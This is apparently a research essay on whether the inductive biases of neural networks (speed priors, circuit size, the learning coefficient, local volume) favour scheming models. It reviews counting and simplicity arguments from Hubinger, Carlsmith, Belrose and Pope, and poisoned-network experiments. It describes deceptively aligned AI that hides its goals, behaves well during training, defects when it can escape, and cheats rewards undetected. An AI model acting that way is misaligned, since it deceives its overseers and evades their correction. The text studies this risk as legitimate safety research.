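If a speed prior penalizes running time heavily enough, it most favors a lookup table of the training examples. Finding an entry takes very few steps, but the table gives no useful answer for an input it doesn't contain. A prior that excludes scheming can therefore still be useless for prediction.

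Penalizing a circuit's size is less likely to favour lookup tables than penalizing its depth, which is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. A table covering every 20-bit input has about a million entries. A circuit can find the right entry by halving the candidates 20 times, so it is shallow, but it needs more than a million gates. A depth penalty therefore favours the table over any rule that needs a deeper circuit, even when a size penalty would favour the rule, as it usually does.

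The parity of 20 bits, for example, takes 19 steps, each of which combines two bits with four gates, for a total of 76 gates. Seven bits take 24 gates, even though parity was the most complex seven-bit function in Mingard's small network, with a formula of 448 terms. Parity is simple by circuit size, as it is by program length, because a circuit can use an intermediate result in later steps.

The two measures disagree about functions with a short description and a long running time. Jacot (2025), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, says these are roughly the tasks on which a learner that looks for the smallest circuit does worse than one that looks for the shortest program. Some legitimate explanations therefore need a prior that doesn't penalize running time as much as simulated universes do.

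### Whether networks favour small circuits

In *Proof idea*, Bushnaq expected λ to correspond to circuit size in feedforward networks, where information passes through each layer once, and to program length in recurrent ones. Nobody has proved this for λ, but two theorems about the size of a network's weights show the same division between feedforward and recurrent networks.

Jacot proved the theorem for networks without loops, specifically for residual networks, in which each layer adds its output to its input. He defines a complexity R by adding up the sizes of the weights, with more emphasis on those that affect the output strongly. If R is small, one can remove all but about R²/ε² connections and change the output by no more than ε, so a small circuit can approximate the network. Conversely, one can turn a family of small circuits into a network with a small R.

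Translating a circuit into a network and back can square the number of gates. If the smallest circuit has 10,000 gates, minimizing R guarantees only a circuit with about 100 million gates. The result applies to hard functions, for which halving the error takes more than four times as many gates. Jacot estimates that language modelling falls well within this class.

Musat proved that for networks that apply the same block repeatedly, the smallest norm scales with program length divided by its logarithm. This differs from the result for networks without loops because only looped networks can reuse their weights.

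Both theorems describe the smallest network that computes a function, but how much a Bayesian learner favors the function depends on the share of all weight settings that compute it. Kaarel Hänni, who took part in the 2024 discussion with Lucius Bushnaq and Dmitry Vaintrob, proposed studying that share by comparing networks with an ideal learner. This learner assumes that a random circuit generated the data, and it gives simpler circuits more prior probability. If a network's prior resembled this learner's, that would explain why the network generalizes. Hänni named two open problems.

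The first is to show that a uniform prior over all circuits up to some size also favours simple ones. Bushnaq's sketch relies on the corresponding result for programs, but Hänni knew of no version for circuits and thought one might hold only up to a certain maximum size.

A rough calculation shows why the maximum circuit size could matter. Suppose each gate is one of two kinds and takes its two inputs from about 1,000 possible places. There are then about 2 million ways to set up a gate, so specifying one takes about 21 bits. A function that needs 10 gates gets at least about 2^(−210) of the prior, because the other gates are free to vary. If we allow a million gates, specifying each one takes about 41 bits, and this lower bound falls to about 2^(−410). The function's actual share might still be larger, but the argument from unused gates no longer shows that it is.

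The second problem is to get from random weights to random circuits. Hänni warned that a proof shouldn't apply to every network, because many combinations of architecture and prior probably generalize badly. His example was an infinitely wide network, which, by calculations he described as loose, combines fixed features of the input and does not learn intermediate results. A circuit with several layers depends on intermediate results, so the comparison might fail for that network. He also doubted that any Bayesian account would fully explain training by gradient descent.

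### Fixed depth, shared weights and written-out reasoning

A standard feedforward network does the same amount of computation for every input. If it has 100 layers, a function that needs only three layers takes as long to run as one that needs all 100. Fixed depth therefore limits the number of sequential steps without penalizing steps within that limit, so a model that schemes has no speed disadvantage if its extra steps fit into layers it would not otherwise use.

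Gradient descent may already favour the smallest depth that works, as several lines of research cited in a comment under *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* suggest. The commenter thought that changing the cause of this bias would be the most direct way to adjust how strongly a network favours speed. Furman and Lau found that the learning coefficient of a deep linear network can fall as depth grows, so λ by itself does not explain a preference for shallow solutions.

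Sharing weights removes most of the remaining penalty for computation. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) measures the length of a transformer's description, which consists of a program for the architecture followed by the values of the independently stored weights. A network that applies one block 1,000 times stores the block's weights once, and the repetition adds only the number 1,000 to the program. In the paper's proofs, adapting an architecture to apply a local rule within a recursive computation adds only a constant number of bits to the architecture's description.

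Written-out reasoning has a similar effect. When a transformer writes intermediate steps and reads them back, it applies all its layers again for every new word. With 100 layers and 10,000 words of reasoning, information can pass through a million layers in a row with no added weights. The fixed number of layers therefore no longer limits how long the model can reason. Musat cites proofs that transformers can simulate any computer by writing out steps, even with weights of fixed precision.

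Developers do pay for this computation, since doubling the length of each training run halves the number of runs a fixed budget allows. They may respond by limiting how long a model can reason, but such a limit is part of the architecture or the training objective, and λ has no separate term for it.

### What the learning coefficient charges for

Each parameter that must be set precisely typically adds ½ to the learning coefficient λ, however many times the network uses it.

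Suppose a recurrent network stores each bit of the 200-bit program in its own weight, and all 200 weights have to be right. Then λ is 100, no matter how many times the loop runs. If a feedforward network has a separate copy of these weights for each of the 2²⁰ repetitions, and every copy has to be right, λ is about 105 million.

Running time can still affect the free energy through the terms that don't grow with n. Suppose a recurrent network multiplies a number by the same weight w in each of T passes, and the correct value of w is 1. The output is proportional to w^T, so for small errors the excess loss is proportional to T²(w − 1)². This is still quadratic in w − 1, so λ is ½ for every T. But the range of acceptable values of w is narrower by a factor of T, which adds ln T nats to the free energy. For 2²⁰ passes that is 20 bits, the same as the penalty under Levin's measure.

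This agreement depends on how errors build up. If each pass makes an existing error 10 percent larger, 1,000 passes multiply it by about 10⁴¹, which adds about 137 bits. The number of added bits then grows in proportion to the running time instead of its logarithm. If the network corrects small errors after each pass, the number of added bits can be close to zero. In Murfet and Troiani's noisy Turing machines, reading a symbol three times takes longer but lowers λ.

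The slow schemer's extra reasoning therefore raises λ only if it needs additional weights. If the schemer can work out which behavior training rewards using the same weights it uses for planning, repeating this reasoning on every run adds nothing to λ. The honest model stores the training objective, so it may need more weights with precise values and have a higher λ than the schemer, even though it does less computation.

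## Simplicity arguments for and against scheming

There are two older arguments that training is likely to produce schemers. One is that many goals would lead a model to scheme, while few would make it honest. The other is that a schemer's goal can be simpler than the one its developers intended. Both involve comparing models that do equally well in training, so both depend on which of these models is more probable under a network's prior.

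### Counting goals and comparing their lengths

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), the transcript of a talk, Evan Hubinger assumes training so varied that a model can do well only if it fully understands what its developers want. Three kinds of model would then behave identically in training.

- An internally aligned model has the intended goal written into its weights.
- A corrigibly aligned model has a goal that refers to something in the world, such as a certain person's wishes, and fills in the details from its knowledge.
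- A deceptively aligned model, or schemer, has some other long-term goal and does well in training only to protect that goal.

Hubinger argues that there is essentially one way to write the intended goal into a model and several ways for the model to refer to it. But there are a huge number of ways to be a schemer, because almost any long-term goal gives a model a reason to behave well until training ends.

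To compare simplicity, he assumes that all three kinds need about the same knowledge of the world and the same planning procedure, so their descriptions differ in length mainly because their goals differ. A schemer can store a very simple goal of its own, as in the argument about speed, so it is the simplest of the three if the training objective is complicated enough.

Joe Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, traces much of the case for expecting schemers to some version of the counting argument, and he distinguishes a strict version from a hazy one. The strict version treats all models that get high reward as equally likely, so training most likely produces the most numerous kind. Carlsmith doubts this because training might favor one whole class of models over another, just as a diner who prefers Mexican food may still choose it in a city with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican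 one. He finds the hazy version persuasive. Because so many goals lead to scheming, he gives the possibility substantial weight until someone explains why training would avoid it.

Training might easily find a non-schemer even if schemers are an enormous majority of the possible models. Carlsmith imagines 2^100 schemer goals for every other goal. If each step of gradient descent can rule out half of the remaining goals, 100 extra steps are enough to single out a non-schemer, and training a very large model may take more than a million steps. This argument holds only if schemers differ from other models in some way that training selects for.

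A 2026 post, *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, describes the general form of a counting argument: if we draw from a space with many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. Much of the dispute about scheming is over which space to draw from.

### How much a simpler goal saves

Carlsmith prefers to measure an algorithm's simplicity by the number of parameters a network uses for it, because the algorithm's length when written as a program depends on the programming language. He then estimates how many parameters a schemer could save.

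Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses 1 percent of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept takes about a million parameters, so leaving one out would save a millionth of the model's capacity. But if training rewards honesty, a schemer still has to represent it in order to understand what training rewards. It can save only on the parameters that specify which concept is its goal. If the model has 2^50 concepts, 50 bits are enough to specify any one of them. At one parameter per bit, the simplest schemer saves at most about 50 parameters out of a trillion. Carlsmith considers this a very small advantage, and adds that a schemer's extra reasoning might need additional parameters.

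Whether 50 parameters are negligible depends on why simplicity matters. If it matters only because it frees parameters for other uses, saving 50 in a trillion will hardly change the reward. But for a Bayesian learner, the odds depend on the difference in bits, not on its share of the total. A saving of 50 bits gives odds of 2^50 (about 10¹⁵) to 1 in favour of the schemer, whatever the size of the model. If the schemer's extra reasoning takes 60 bits, though, the odds are about 1,000 to 1 against it. Both the saving and the extra reasoning are tiny compared with a trillion, so we can't tell which model the prior favours just from knowing that the saving is small.

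If training strongly favored simple goals, and "maximize hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal, then even a model trained to collect gold coins should become a schemer with that goal. Carlsmith is sceptical of such predictions, partly because he doubts that we can ignore the path training takes.

### Belrose and Pope's comparison with overfitting

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope object that the same kind of counting would show that neural networks never generalize. Their example is a network that learned to add numbers of up to four digits from 992 solved problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers. About 10^430,096,561 functions fit the 992 examples, and almost all of them give wrong answers to nearly all the other problems. Yet the network generalized to new problems. The argument also implies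 that larger networks should generalize worse, since they can express more functions, but wider networks usually generalize better.

Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but generalize badly. Researchers have made "poisoned" networks by adding a term to the loss that rewards wrong answers on a separate set of examples. In one experiment, ordinary training produced a network with 98.5 percent test accuracy. Some networks nearby in parameter space had nearly perfect training accuracy but less than 53 percent test accuracy, where guessing would give 50 percent.

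Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that we should treat possibilities as equally likely when we have no reason to favour any of them. Its results depend on how we divide up the possibilities. For example, if we treated every orientation of a die in space as equally likely, we would expect it to often come to rest on a corner.

They also doubt that a trained model has a goal that one could swap for another without changing the rest of the model. They describe a hospital planner that asks a language model for many plans and picks the one that a classifier rates as least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. They expect that, given more plans to choose from, the planner will find ones that exploit the classifier's errors, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating, but they don't expect it to plot against the hospital to avoid lawsuits. Overall,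 they put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously in future AI systems at perhaps 0.1 percent or less.

### Counting weights instead of functions

Hubinger answered that a counting argument should count programs or weight settings, not functions. Suppose a network can store a million bits. A lookup table of its training examples takes 500,000 of them, and a general rule takes 1,000. As in Bushnaq's proof sketch, unused bits can take any value, so the rule has 2^499,000 times as many settings as the table. If we count this way, networks should generalize, so the comparison with overfitting no longer discredits counting arguments.

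This correction also means that counting goals is not enough. There may be many more possible goals for schemers, but a schemer with any of them needs weights to carry out its reasoning, and those weights can no longer vary freely. Hubinger conceded that nobody understands the parameter space of neural networks well enough to do the count properly.

A later comment under Belrose and Pope's post argued that counting and simplicity are the same consideration. The text "The goal is" is shorter than "The goal is helpfulness". If a program contains only the shorter text and reads its goal from the bits that follow, each setting of those bits gives a different goal. The large number of schemer goals and the short description of a schemer then both result from leaving those bits unspecified.

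Another reader asked what counting goals adds once we weight them by simplicity, citing a video game experiment. An agent trained to collect a coin that was always at the right edge of the level learned to go right instead. Moving the coin in about 2 percent of the training episodes was enough to correct this, although countless strange goals would also have fitted those episodes. The reply was that this agent was far too simple to scheme. For a model that can scheme, every long-term goal fits the training data, so moving the coin doesn't rule any of them out.

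The success of neural networks shows that training favours functions with some property, but this is evidence against scheming only if schemers lack that property. If the property is simplicity, whether schemers lack it is the point in dispute. Belrose and Pope mention two more specific biases. Deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which makes long chains of reasoning hard to implement. Networks also favour functions whose output changes little when the input changes, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to a subtle sign that it can escape. These are the right kind of argument because they concern which functions are easy to implement in the weights, but they don't show how large the effect is.

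### The two arguments in terms of λ

A small model shows how both arguments can affect the volume of good weights around a solution.

Suppose ten weights determine a model's goal. In an honest model, a small error in any of them makes it aim at slightly the wrong thing, and the training loss rises with the square of the error. These weights therefore add 10 × ½ = 5 to its LLC. A schemer behaves well in training whatever its goal is, so the same weights can take any value and add nothing to its LLC. However, the reasoning that leads it to behave well requires precise values for k other weights, which add k/2. The remaining weights contribute equally to both models.

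| Precise weights needed for the schemer's reasoning | Schemer's LLC minus the honest model's | Log odds for the schemer after a million samples, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | +69 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | +5 | −69 |

A difference of 69 nats corresponds to odds of about 10³⁰ to 1, close to the 2^100 in Carlsmith's example. An honest model could offset this difference if its training loss were only 0.00007 nats per sample lower.

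The counting argument doesn't always imply a difference in λ. If the training loss is the same for every value of the goal weights, the honest model and the schemers around it have the same LLC. The odds then depend only on the honest model's share of these values, and more data doesn't change the odds. Which case applies depends on whether a slightly wrong goal makes an honest model do worse in training. Hubinger assumes in his talk that it does, because the training environment is full of situations that expose small errors in the goal.

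We can't determine k from either argument. It could be close to zero if the schemer reuses its planning weights, or well above ten if the reasoning needs its own circuits, so the sign of the difference is an empirical question.

The LLC has the practical advantage that we can use it to compare two networks without first separating their goals from their planning, a separation that Belrose and Pope doubt is possible. We still need another way to tell which network is the schemer, because λ doesn't depend on behaviour outside the training distribution.

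### The volume around networks that generalize badly

Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimated something close to the required volume in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*. They start from a trained network and consider all the weights they can reach in a straight line while keeping the average divergence from the network's original predictions within 0.01 nats. The local volume is the probability that random initial weights would fall in this region.

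1. Choose a random direction in the space of weights.
2. Search for the distance at which the divergence reaches 0.01 nats.
3. Raise the distance to the power N, the number of weights, and average over many directions. A correction accounts for the bell-shaped distribution of the initial weights.

The large exponent makes this estimate difficult. In a network with 3.4 million weights, a direction that extends 1 percent further counts about 10^14,700 times as much. A sample of a few hundred directions will almost certainly miss the ones that matter most, so the estimate is nearly always too low. Scherlis and Belrose reduce the error by sampling flatter directions more often, using information that the Adam optimizer already records during training. Because the estimate is very unlikely to be much too high, they treat larger results as more accurate.

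For a Pythia language model with 31 million weights, Scherlis and Belrose estimate a probability of one in 10^360,000,000. This is about 39 bits per weight, more than the 32 bits that computers normally use to store one. Either the estimate is still far too low, or the distribution of initial weights is a very inefficient code for trained ones. They say it is unclear how close their estimates are to the true volumes.

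In the comparison most relevant to scheming, Scherlis and Belrose trained two versions of an image classifier with 3.4 million weights on small photographs in ten categories. They trained one normally and poisoned the other, so that it did well on its training images but badly on others. By the end of training, the poisoned network had the smaller local volume, even when they measured the divergence only on the clean training images, on which both networks behave alike. A flaw can therefore affect a network's local volume even when that volume is measured on data where the flaw doesn't affect behaviour.

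For about the first 30,000 training steps, though, the poisoned network had the larger volume. Scherlis and Belrose explain that at first the extra term in the loss only slowed the network's learning. A comparison of volumes can therefore give the opposite answer if one network has learned less than the other.

A poisoned network is also a poor model of a schemer. To be right on its training images and wrong on similar new ones, it has to tell the two apart, which probably requires memorizing many details of individual images. A schemer only needs to use its general knowledge to recognize when it can safely stop behaving well. The experiment gives good reason to expect memorization to take up less volume, but a schemer doesn't need to memorize anything.

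The experiment doesn't measure λ either. When Scherlis and Belrose varied the permitted divergence, the volume of the Pythia model scaled with an exponent of about N/2, as it would in a regular model. The image classifiers gave a similar result over most of the range. If two networks of the same size have the same exponent, any difference in their volumes must come from the constant factor. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that the exponent is due to using divergence instead of training loss, or to the bell-shaped prior, which limits how much flat directions can contribute to the volume.

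Sampling too few directions could have the same effect. Suppose the loss is w₁² and doesn't depend on w₂. The true volume shrinks like √ε, so λ is ½. In almost any random direction, the distance to the edge of the region also shrinks like √ε, and squaring it gives ε, which suggests an exponent of 1. Only directions very close to the w₂ axis reveal the free weight.

Scherlis and Belrose hope that such estimates will eventually help detect backdoors and scheming. A direct test would compare honest and deceptive networks with the same training loss. In the second phase of the mouse experiment by Elliott and colleagues, λ̂ had a standard deviation of 47 across networks. With that much variation, the test would need about 700 networks of each kind to detect a difference of 5 in mean λ̂ with reasonable confidence, even if the sampler had no bias.

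### The path of training and later rewards

Even an exact measurement of volume would leave out how training reaches each solution. Scherlis and Belrose express this as a product. For two regions A and B with low training loss,

P(A)/P(B) = (volume of A / volume of B) × (density in A / density in B)

The density is how many times more likely training is, on average, to reach a point in the region than random initialization is. Suppose schemers occupy 10³⁰ times as much volume as honest models, but training is 10³⁵ times less likely to reach a typical schemer than a typical honest model. Training is then 100,000 times more likely to produce an honest model than a schemer.

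Scherlis and Belrose think training probably does not sample exactly from a Bayesian posterior. Simple gradient descent, for example, moves towards a minimum much faster in steep directions than in shallow ones. By the time it has reduced the distance to the minimum by a factor of 22,000 in a direction of curvature 1, it has reduced the distance in a direction of curvature 0.01 by only about 10 percent. A Bayesian posterior would be just 10 times wider in the second direction than in the first. Scherlis and Belrose find it more plausible that volume determines which of several separate regions training ends up in.

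Hubinger's talk makes a separate argument for the case where the path of training matters a great deal. Early in training, a model has only rough substitutes for the intended goal, and correcting them brings smaller and smaller gains. If the model already understands how it is being trained, turning one of these substitutes into a long-term goal gives it an immediate reason to do everything that training rewards. This small change brings a large benefit, so gradient descent may find it quickly. After that, the goal has no effect on performance, so training no longer corrects it.

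This argument doesn't require the schemer to have a lower λ, and a different order of events would reverse it. If the model acquires the right goal before it understands its training, becoming a schemer brings no further gain. Hubinger considers this order unlikely when the goal is complicated, but thinks it could happen when the goal is as simple as predicting text. He leaned slightly towards the view that the path training takes matters little, but he cites contrary evidence from experiments in which copies of the language model BERT, trained further on the same data, sometimes generalized very differently.

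After language models have learned to predict text, developers usually train them on rewards. This replaces the loss function, so a solution's LLC can change. Models with the same loss under the old function can also have different losses under the new one. If rewards give an honest model an advantage equivalent to 0.001 nats per episode, about 69,000 episodes offset the 69 nats in the example above. But a schemer that knows what the developers reward can earn the same rewards, and more if the scoring also rewards undetected cheating.
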